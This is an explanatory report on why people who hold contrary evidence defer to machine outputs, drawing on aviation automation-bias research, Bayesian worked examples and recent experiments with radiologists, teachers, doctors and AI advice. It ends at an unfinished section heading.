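# Why people who have evidence against a machine's output often defer to it or fail to overturn it

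## What it means to dispute a machine's output

*Complaint* (Keyser-Cooper, 2025) alleges that in September 2023 a police officer in Reno, Nevada, was holding a man's valid driving licence but arrested him because a casino's face-recognition software had identified him as someone else. Keyser-Cooper is the man's lawyer.

This report covers decisions that follow a machine's output even though someone involved has contrary evidence. An output is anything a system produces about a case, such as a match, a score, a fraud flag, a calculated debt, a recommendation or a written answer. Contrary evidence is information that counts against the output and is available before the decision is final.

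Evidence against a machine's output need not be conclusive. A licence can be forged and a doctor's first impression can be mistaken, so deferring to the machine is sometimes sensible. These cases differ from ordinary machine error because the people involved already had the information they needed to question the result.

### Four disputes and who can settle them

"Disputing the machine" can mean at least four different things, and they differ most in who has the power to change the result.

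A radiologist may read a scan as clear and then see that software has marked a tumour on it. She decides alone which reading to accept, and she needs nobody's permission to keep her first one. If she drops a correct reading for a wrong output, she has overruled her own judgement.

A reviewer is someone whose job is to check a machine's output, such as a caseworker looking over a fraud flag. The reviewer can in principle reject the output, though a supervisor may have to agree. An override is a decision to act against the output. The facts usually concern someone else's life, so the reviewer often gets the evidence against the output second-hand and has to decide whether to believe it.

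The affected person, meaning the person the output is about, tends to know the facts best but can't change anything directly. Contestation, the attempt to have an output or the resulting decision changed, works only through someone else, such as a reviewer, an agency or a court. The man in Reno had valid identification with him, but the officer still made the decision (This Is Reno, 2026).

A language model (a system trained on text that produces written answers, such as the model behind a chatbot) may change its answer when a user objects, whereas a calculated debt stays the same when somebody disputes it. The user normally has the final say, because the new answer has no effect outside the conversation until someone acts on it and the user is free to ignore both versions. However, whether the model changes or repeats its answer is poor evidence of whether the original was right.

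Confusing these kinds of dispute leads to bad inferences. An experiment in which students may freely switch their answers after seeing a computer's is useful evidence about the radiologist. It is much weaker evidence about a caseworker who must justify every override to a manager, and almost no evidence about whether an appeal will succeed. A single event can also involve more than one kind of dispute. In Reno, the officer had to decide as a reviewer whether to accept the match, while the man in handcuffs was contesting it.

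### Automation bias in the flight simulator

Much of the early research on why people defer to machines comes from aviation. In the 1990s, cockpit computers were taking over work such as navigating and diagnosing faults, and researchers working with NASA's Ames Research Center studied how this affected pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with electronic displays through simulated flights that gave them opportunities to make automation-related errors. They described the problem as the use of "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Automation bias now commonly has a broader meaning, the tendency to favour an automated output over other available information, even when that information is correct.

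The shortcut produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not alert them to it. For example, an engine overheats, the warning system stays silent, and the pilot never looks at the temperature gauge. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite contrary readings from other instruments. For example, the computer reports a fire in engine 1, the gauges show that engine 2 is failing, and the pilot shuts down engine 1. Commission errors are more relevant to disputed outputs, since an omission error involves no output to dispute.

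*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that compared people with and without a machine's help on the same events. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They kept a symbol aligned with a moving target by joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the aided group that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always right, so a participant who noticed a conflict had no good reason to follow the aid.

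Aided participants missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid failed to flag, while unaided participants missed 0.18. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses out of six implies 59%.) Aided participants also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one participant followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

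Participants guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. On average, they underrated the aid and followed it anyway, so too much trust in the machine does not explain this very well. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that participants erred more because they delegated the work than because they thought highly of the aid.

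The aid was also useful. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, aided participants gave about 11 more correct responses than unaided participants did. This gain outweighed their errors on the other 12 events, and they averaged 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for unaided participants. Taking the aid away to prevent automation bias would have made these students worse at the task.

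In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Some students worked alone, and others worked with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to do. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. She told a third group that they must verify and also explained the two kinds of error to them. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. The co-pilot, the on-screen prompt and the order to verify without an explanation made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Explaining the errors reduced commissions but not omissions. Students who heard the explanation averaged 2.59 comm
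ission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could verify.

Experience helps somewhat. In a 1998 comparison, pilots with around 440 flight hours caught more automation failures than non-pilots did. But in another study, every pilot who received a false automated alert with an instruction to shut off an engine shut it off, although the same pilots insisted in an interview that they would only reduce the power to idle.

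### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

A person who makes a commission error, following a machine's wrong output despite contrary readings on the gauges, may never have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and given them too little weight. If the person never checked, showing them the evidence should be enough, but if they saw it and discounted it, showing them more may achieve nothing.

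Skitka tried to separate the two with written scenarios, in which participants could not miss the conflicting information. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated a fault in one engine, and the gauges indicated a fault in the other. Each student made 18 choices under different stated reliabilities (for example, the computer is right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%). Skitka scored a choice for the computer as +1 and a choice for the gauges as −1, so a general preference for the computer would push the average above zero. The average was 0.01 for the aircraft scenario, −0.01 for one about a car and 0.04 for one about a nuclear reactor, each with different students. In the aircraft scenario, most students chose whichever source had the higher stated reliability.

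Skitka concluded that commission errors arise mainly because people fail to look, and she called this encouraging because better displays and training can direct attention. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on students who had an exact reliability figure for each source and read about both sources side by side in one short text. A police officer or a caseworker rarely has either advantage. An average of zero can also hide people who lean in opposite directions, and in the aircraft scenario the scores did cluster around two points, one on the computer's side and one on the gauges'. The scenarios therefore show that people can weigh a machine's output fairly when someone has laid out the evidence for them, but they don't show what happens when a person sees the contrary evidence and has to guess how much it is worth.

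The same scenarios suggested a rival explanation for some of the simulator results, which is that people may prefer doing something to doing nothing. In the simulator, the aid generally indicated that an action was needed, while the gauges generally indicated that no action or a different one was needed. In the reactor scenario, only one source at a time indicated a shutdown, and students leaned towards the computer when it did (0.36) and towards the gauges when they did (−0.38). This preference for action was stronger when ignoring a correct warning could release radioactivity. A face match or a fraud flag similarly prompts an arrest or an investigation, while the evidence against it usually favours leaving someone alone. Some apparent deference to machines may therefore be a tendency to act on warnings, whatever their source.

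### Complacency and the person left to supervise

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires, usually because it has worked well so far. The standard sign is that people detect fewer malfunctions when the automation is running than when they work by hand. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers had a device that identified conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the session, considerably fewer controllers noticed a conflict than when they handled the traffic manually. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), the effect appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

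Researchers disagree about where complacency stops and automation bias starts. Mosier and colleagues counted both omissions and commissions as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, say instead that wrong advice triggers automation bias, while a failure to notice missing advice reflects complacency. The second division is more useful for disputed outputs because it separates whether a person is still watching (complacency) from what they do with an output once they see it (automation bias). The two still overlap, because a person who has stopped checking the gauges will also miss the reading that contradicts a wrong instruction.

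Telling people to pay attention is a weak answer to complacency, as the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate most of a job and leave the human operator to do whatever they could not automate, watch the machine, and step in when it fails. This monitoring is exhausting, and because operators no longer do the ordinary work, they lose practice in the skills they need to intervene. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated plant need more training than before, because the moments when they must step in are rare and crucial.

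Her argument also applies to people who review outputs for a living. As a system makes fewer errors, its reviewers get less practice at telling wrong outputs from right ones. A caseworker who has not calculated a debt by hand for five years may hold a payslip that contradicts the system and be unable to say which is wrong. A reminder to stay sceptical would not fix this, because the caseworker lacks the skill to check the calculation. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) raise the same concern about current AI in *AI Safety and Automation Bias: The Downside of Human-in-the-Loop*. They draw on incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air-defence units, and warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

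### When people reject the machine

People also reject a machine's advice when they should not. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice from a machine when one would accept the same advice from a human. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, who reviewed this literature in 2020, define it as a biased assessment of the algorithm relative to a human agent. A reviewer who rejects a wrong face match therefore shows no aversion, and neither does one who would have doubted a colleague's identification just as much.

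People tend to forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a person's, even when the machine makes fewer of them. They resist its advice more when the stakes are high, when the question is moral, and when the alternative is their own judgement or a human expert's. They also resist a system that decides by itself more than one that only advises. But Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people often prefer algorithmic to human judgement, a pattern they named algorithm appreciation, so this resistance does not amount to a general dislike of machines.

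Engineering psychologists have long treated over-reliance and under-reliance on automation as a pair. Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance misuse, and use disuse for cases where people switch off or ignore automation that would have helped them. For a single output, over-reliance means accepting it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. The same reviewer can make both errors. Parasuraman and Riley list trust, mental workload and risk among the influences on whether people use automation, but add that these interact and that individuals differ so much that prediction is difficult.

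Researchers have documented both failures, so it is more useful to ask when each one occurs than whether people trust machines too much in general. Counting how often people agree with a system cannot show when either failure occurs, because agreement is a mistake only when the output is wrong.

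## How much weight the machine's answer deserves

A person who has to accept or reject an output usually can't know whether it is right. They can ask how probable it is, given the output and the evidence against it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, answers that question, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. For a disputed output, the rule is:

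odds that the output is right after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (chance of this evidence if the output is right ÷ chance of this evidence if the output is wrong)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing. Contrary evidence has a ratio below 1, and the closer the ratio is to zero, the stronger the evidence.

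### A worked example

In an invented example, a casino's camera screens 10,000 visitors, 5 of whom are banned. It catches 90% of the banned visitors and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. On average it flags 4.5 banned visitors and about 10 of the other 9,995, so an alert is right about 31% of the time, or odds of about 0.45 to 1.

To decide how much weight an alert deserves, the guard needs to know the chance that a flagged visitor is innocent, which is 69%. The camera sounds 99.9% reliable because it wrongly flags only 1 innocent visitor in 1,000. Most of its alerts are still wrong because only 5 of the 10,000 visitors are banned. If 50 were banned, about 82% of the same camera's alerts would be right.

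Now a flagged visitor shows the guard a valid driving licence in another name. Suppose that 95% of innocent visitors would show one, and that 1% of banned visitors would show a forged or borrowed one. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 95, or about 0.01. Multiplying the odds of 0.45 by this ratio gives about 0.005, so the chance that the alert is right falls from 31% to about 0.5%.

Suppose instead that alerts were right 99% of the time, or odds of 99 to 1. Dividing those odds by 95 to account for the licence leaves about 1.04 to 1, a 51% chance that the alert is right. The guard should now be almost undecided, despite having had excellent reason to trust the alert.

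These results depend heavily on the assumption that only 1% of banned visitors carry a convincing licence in another name. The table shows the chance that the flagged visitor is banned if that figure is 10%, and also if the visitor has no licence and simply denies being the banned person.

| What the flagged visitor offers | If alerts are right 31% of the time | If alerts are right 99% of the time |
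|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 99% |
| A denial (made by all innocent and 90% of banned visitors) | 29% | 98.9% |
| A licence (shown by 95% of innocent and 10% of banned visitors) | 4.5% | 91% |
| A licence (shown by 95% of innocent and 1% of banned visitors) | 0.5% | 51% |

### When deferring is right

The visitor's denial is weak evidence because most banned people would deny being the banned person, just as innocent people do. A guard with a 99% reliable alert and only a denial against it should believe the alert. The visitor may be upset and may even be telling the truth, but the guard would hear much the same thing from nearly everyone the camera flags.

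Whether an output is probable enough to act on depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a missed case. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) assume that a radiologist should act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. They estimated that the median radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a missed case. For that radiologist, recommending treatment or a follow-up makes sense once the odds of disease pass one to two, which is a one in three chance.

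A guard deciding whether to detain somebody should set the bar much higher. If wrongly detaining a visitor is nine times as bad as letting a banned one in, the guard needs odds of at least 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, that the visitor is banned. The 31% alert falls short of that even when the visitor offers no evidence. The 99% alert justifies detention unless the visitor shows a licence that only 1% of banned visitors could show. But a 31% chance is ample reason to ask for identification, since asking barely inconveniences an innocent visitor. Whether the guard should rely on an alert therefore depends on what the guard plans to do in response.

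### A similarity score is not a probability

The guard in the example knew how often alerts were right. A face-recognition system usually provides a similarity score instead, a measure of how alike two images are. A score of 0.95 does not mean a 95% chance that the images show the same person.

To turn a score into a probability, the guard would need to know how often two images of the same person score that high, how often images of two different people do, and how likely it was beforehand that this visitor was on the list. The first two give the likelihood ratio, and the third gives the starting odds. Two casinos could run the same software and get the same scores, yet an alert could be right 31% of the time at one and 82% at the other.

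The length of the list also matters, because the software compares each visitor with every entry, and each comparison is another chance for a false match. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two different people have a one in a million chance of scoring above the alert level. An innocent visitor then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off an alert if the list has 1,000 people, and nearly a 1 in 10 chance if it has 100,000, even though the software is just as good at comparing faces.

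Some systems report probabilities, and a well-made one is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out to be true. A person can use a calibrated figure as the starting odds in Bayes' rule if their cases resemble the ones used to check the calibration.

### Evidence that overlaps with the output

Bayes' rule is harder to apply when the new evidence is not independent of the machine's output. Suppose the guard compares the flagged visitor with the banned person's photograph and thinks they look alike. The guard would say this of 95% of banned visitors and only 5% of innocent visitors picked at random. If the comparison were independent of the alert, it would multiply the odds that the alert is right by 19, raising the chance from 31% to 90%.

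But the camera flags innocent people because they resemble somebody on the list, so the guard might also see a resemblance in, say, 70% of them. The correct ratio is then 95 ÷ 70, or about 1.4, and the chance rises only to 38%. The guard and the camera are both responding to the same face, so a guard who treats the two responses as separate confirmations counts the same evidence twice.

When someone disputes the wage record behind a debt, a caseworker who reruns the calculation on the same record gets even weaker confirmation. The rerun checks only the arithmetic and will produce the same debt whether the record is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

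The name on a licence has little to do with the shape of a face, so the earlier example could treat it as independent. In general, the weight of the evidence should depend on how much likelier it is if the output is right than if it is wrong, among cases where the system has produced this output. The same test applies in reverse to someone who forms an opinion before seeing a machine's answer. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) make the value of an AI's recommendation depend on what it adds to the information the person already has.

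### What the system was never given

Private information is something the person knows about the case that the system was never given. It deserves special weight because the output cannot already reflect it. The licence is private information, since the camera captures only a face.

A pale patch on a chest X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely explanation, but if the patient has no cough, cancer becomes more probable. The AI model that Agarwal and colleagues used works from the image alone, so a radiologist with the patient's history has relevant information that the model lacks. That information can justify rejecting the model's output even if the model is more accurate than the radiologist on average, because the average includes many patients whose history would not have changed the diagnosis.

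Disagreeing with a machine does not by itself mean that a person has private information. A radiologist who looks at the same image and sees no patch has a second opinion on shared evidence. That opinion may be valuable, but its value depends on how well the radiologist reads images. The missing cough, by contrast, would matter even if the radiologist read images worse than the model does.

### Measuring how far people defer

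When the answer is a number, researchers often measure how much people defer using weight on advice. They ask for an estimate, show the advice, and ask again. Weight on advice is the distance the estimate moves towards the advice, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Someone who first guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 45 has moved 5 of a possible 20, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

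For outputs that a person either accepts or rejects, two rates are more useful. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. Skitka's students in the flight simulator had an over-reliance rate of 65%.

Overall agreement with the system can't replace these rates. If 90 of 100 outputs are right, a reviewer who rejects exactly the 10 wrong ones has over-reliance and under-reliance rates of zero. A reviewer who rejects 10 right ones and accepts everything else has an over-reliance rate of 100% and an under-reliance rate of 11%. Both agree with the system 90 times out of 100, but they differ in sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

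Few studies have yet objectively measured whether people rely on AI when they should. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) started with 729 search results and kept 22 such studies. They excluded several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI, or how often people switched their answers. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about people who review outputs for a living.

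A high over-reliance rate does not prove bad judgement. Suppose a guard's alerts are right 99% of the time, and the only evidence against them is the denials of the people they flag. The guard is right to accept every alert, but will then accept all the wrong ones too, for an over-reliance rate of 100%. The rate counts against a person's judgement only when they had, or could easily have got, evidence that should have changed their mind.

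### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues tested how closely the judgements of trained professionals follow Bayes' rule. They had 227 radiologists read old chest X-rays with four sets of information: the image alone, the image with an AI model's probabilities, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The radiologists reported how probable each medical condition was on a slider. Most of these medical conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

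The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own closer to them, reducing the average gap by 18%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average effect was flat because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped radiologists when it put the probability of a condition close to zero, and it made them worse when it put the probability in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and hurt those who had been confident that a condition was absent.

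To find out why, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule that lets people weight each source too heavily or too lightly:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. A perfect reasoner gives the AI's prediction (b) and their own information (d) a weight of 1 each, and allows for any overlap between the two. The best-fitting model put b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so a prediction that on its own should have multiplied the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect and reserve the term automation bias for people who weight the AI more heavily than their own information.

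The AI sometimes did harm because the radiologists treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. Their other error, automation neglect, cannot explain the harm, because someone who adjusts an estimate in the right direction but not far enough still ends up nearer the correct probability than before.

This can push someone the wrong way. In an invented example, a condition affects 15% of patients, a radiologist who has seen a suspicious shadow puts the chance at 70%, and the AI puts it at 30%. On its own, 30% looks like support because it is twice the usual rate, so the radiologist raises their estimate. But the AI has processed the same shadow and still arrived at only 30%, which may well be a reason to lower the estimate. The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, the AI's prediction supported moving the estimate in one direction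 on its own and in the opposite direction once combined with what the radiologist had seen. In those assessments, seeing the AI's prediction raised the average error by 0.042, compared with an average error of 0.22 across the whole experiment.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and a model in which they report the higher of their own probability and the AI's fitted the data less well. Both results are evidence against the explanation that radiologists fear being sued for a missed disease, since that fear would make them willing to raise a probability but reluctant to lower one.

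The estimates describe a typical radiologist, and 48% of the radiologists did improve with the AI. The researchers had not preregistered this part of the analysis. But the result suggests that deference is not just a matter of giving a machine too much weight, because these radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average and it still led them into errors they would not have made alone. They had to look at the X-ray to answer, whereas Skitka's students could follow the aid without checking the gauges. Automation neglect in one experiment is therefore compatible with automation bias in the other.

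People can also respond too little to a machine without underrating it. In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, online participants judged whether statements were true, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its assessment were less accurate than the AI alone. The paper estimates that this was almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information, since they gave the AI's predictions about the right weight. Telling such people how accurate the AI is would not address the problem, because they already have a fair idea of its accuracy.

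### Giving every case the same weight

The weight people give an algorithm can also look sensible on average while being wrong in every case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) proposed that people use "naïve advice-weighting", which means mixing their own prediction with the algorithm's in a fixed proportion, whether or not they have valuable information that the algorithm lacks.

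Suppose an algorithm predicts that a shop will sell 100 umbrellas next week, and the manager always settles halfway between the algorithm's figure and her own. In an ordinary week, she guesses 60 from the same sales records the algorithm uses, but she analyzes them less carefully. She should adopt its 100, but she settles on 80. The following week, the algorithm again predicts 100, but she knows roadworks will close the shop for half the week, so she predicts 50. She should keep her 50, but she settles on 75. The right weights on the algorithm's advice were 1 and 0, which average 0.5. She used 0.5 both times, so a researcher who looked only at her average weight would find nothing wrong.

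In the first experiment, online participants could see an algorithm's predictions as they predicted demand for 20 products. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight regardless of how valuable their private information was, so they followed it too closely when that information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't. This increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%. The same habit would be dangerous in a reviewer who has learned that a system is usually right and therefore gives a valid licence no more weight than a bare denial. But forecasting sales is very different from deciding whether to arrest someone, and the experiment does not show that reviewers behave like this.

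In a second experiment, participants saw which information the algorithm used, but not how it used it, and their error fell by 25%. This makes sense because people can't tell whether the algorithm has already accounted for the roadworks unless they know what information it used. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants to depart from the algorithm's answer only when their private information gave them reason to, instead of averaging, and error fell by 34%.

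*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* gives a theoretical reason to expect such a gain. It compares asking people for their own forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust for information it doesn't use. Asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions because human forecasts contain random error. The shop manager is bad at estimating ordinary umbrella sales from old records, but she only needs to report that the shop will be closed for half the week.

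## Experiments on people who start out right

The shop manager who wrote down 50 and then settled on 75 gave up the better estimate, which researchers can tell because both figures were recorded. Most experiments with wrong advice don't record a first estimate. Participants see the machine's answer together with the question, so researchers can't tell whether someone who ends up wrong started out right.

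Suppose 40 out of 100 people would answer a question correctly on their own. A machine shows all 100 the same wrong answer, and 80 accept it. Only 20 people rejected it, so at least 20 of the 40 must have lost a right answer. All 40 did if everyone who rejected the machine's answer had a different wrong answer of their own. The 80% acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't show how many people lost a right answer.

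Recording each person's answer before they see the advice shows whether that person started out right. Comparing people who get advice with people who don't shows how many right answers the group loses, but not who lost them or whether those people had formed an answer before the advice.

### Drones, mammograms and a lost robot

In Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), participants in a simulated drone mission identified targets from briefly shown images as enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, and then decided again. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no information. Participants still reversed their first identification most of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. They were not trained drone operators, and the images left them unsure to begin with.

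Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right on 80% of the mammograms with a correct suggestion and on 20% of those with a wrong one. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists gave no rating before seeing the suggestion, so they might have made some of the errors without it.

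In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, then released artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, although half of them had just watched it lose its way. The researchers could not tell which way each person would have gone without the robot.

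### Right answers that people never give

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Each participant answered the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, because language models tend to invent such details. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

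In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and participants who could consult the model declined 6%. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. The gap was wider this time, at 44% without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In Studies 2 and 3, participants chose whether to see the model's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically.

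| | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. If AI had only replaced "I don't know" with wrong guesses, that share would have stayed the same. Access to AI was assigned at random, so the group without it is a fair guide to how the others would have answered alone. By that comparison, the advice reduced correct answers by about two thirds.

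Marcoccia and colleagues infer that people "abandoned answers they knew, or could have reached". The researchers didn't ask people for their own answers before showing them the machine's, so the data can't show whether people discounted what they remembered or never tried to remember it.

They also argue that following such bad advice cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The delegation turned out badly, but the decision to delegate may still have been sensible. The participants got no feedback on the model's accuracy, and people who use such models have reason to expect a decent answer to a film question. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the rest. For a participant with no memory of the film, it was reasonable to trust the model, even though the experiment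 had arranged for its advice to be bad. The criticism holds only for the quarter or so of questions that participants would have got right alone.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found a similar loss with reasoning problems instead of memories. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each puzzle has a tempting wrong answer. One standard puzzle is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is 5, because each machine takes 5 minutes to make one widget.

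Shaw and Nave let participants consult an AI assistant and secretly controlled whether it was right. Access to the assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong, compared with working alone. They call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation.

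According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. That figure is more striking than the 15-point fall in accuracy, but it is weaker evidence about people who start out right, because many people get these puzzles wrong without help. The fall is a net difference between groups, so it does not show which participants had the right answer before giving it up. The assistant also raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right, so it helped participants overall unless it was wrong more than about 60% of the time.

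### When the evidence is on the screen

Researchers don't need to collect a first answer from participants if they show everyone the contrary evidence. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. A list on the same screen labelled each of the five answers correct or incorrect. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair grade was 2. The proposed grade was three points off in both versions. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and the others that an AI had, then asked each teacher for their own grade.

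When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.59 points away. The raw difference is only 0.20 points, but Goulas and colleagues estimated it at 0.30 after adjusting for characteristics such as subject, county and experience. Their headline figure of 22% comes from this adjusted estimate. When the grade was too lenient, its supposed source made no reliable difference.

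The proposed grade itself influenced teachers much more than the AI label did. When the proposed grade was three points too harsh, 46% of the error remained if the grade came from a colleague and 53% if it came from an AI. When it was three points too lenient, 64% and 60% remained. Some teachers may have sincerely thought that one correct answer in five deserved more than 2 points. But that would not explain why teachers kept much of the error when the proposed grade was too harsh, whether it came from a colleague or an AI.

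Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The paper tests this with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect runs through teachers' opinions of the grader. It attributes 73% of the effect in the harsh version to perceived ability. However, the teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, although strictness narrowed the gap. This fits poorly with the idea that teachers deferred because they thought the AI was better. They also gave these ratings after grading, so they may have chosen them partly to justify the grade they had already given.

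Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. The classification was worthless, because 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered, so evidence against the classification accumulated over time.

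They gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both groups was 50, which is the difference between the two recovery rates.

In a second experiment with 118 doctors, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. The high recovery rate misled them, because most of the patients they treated would have got better anyway.

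The doctors may have kept trusting the AI's label despite this evidence because following it produced cases that seemed to confirm it. In the second experiment, the average doctor treated about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 16 of those recover. Among the other 30, the doctor treated 11 and saw about 8 recover. A doctor who remembers the cases where they gave the drug and it seemed to work will remember twice as many from the first group. To see that the drug was useless, the doctor had to compare these recoveries with those of untreated patients.

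It is less clear whether the doctors made this mistake because the labels came from an AI. Vinas and colleagues had no group that saw the same labels from a human, and no group that saw no labels. Their team had earlier found the same pattern among internet users, using a classification that the team did not present as the work of an AI. The doctors also knew nothing about the disease beforehand, and nobody told them whether the system had been validated, so it was sensible to give the labels some weight at the start, but they were wrong to keep believing them after 60 patients.

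In the 2023 experiment described in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants learned to classify images of tissue by the proportion of dark and light cells. Half of them then saw a fictitious AI's label above each image, while the other half worked unassisted. The label was right for 50 of the 60 images and wrong for all ten with 40% dark cells. The paper reports that assisted participants copied these errors and kept making them after the AI was removed, though the cells that contradicted the label were visible throughout.

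### Quiz teams that keep their answers

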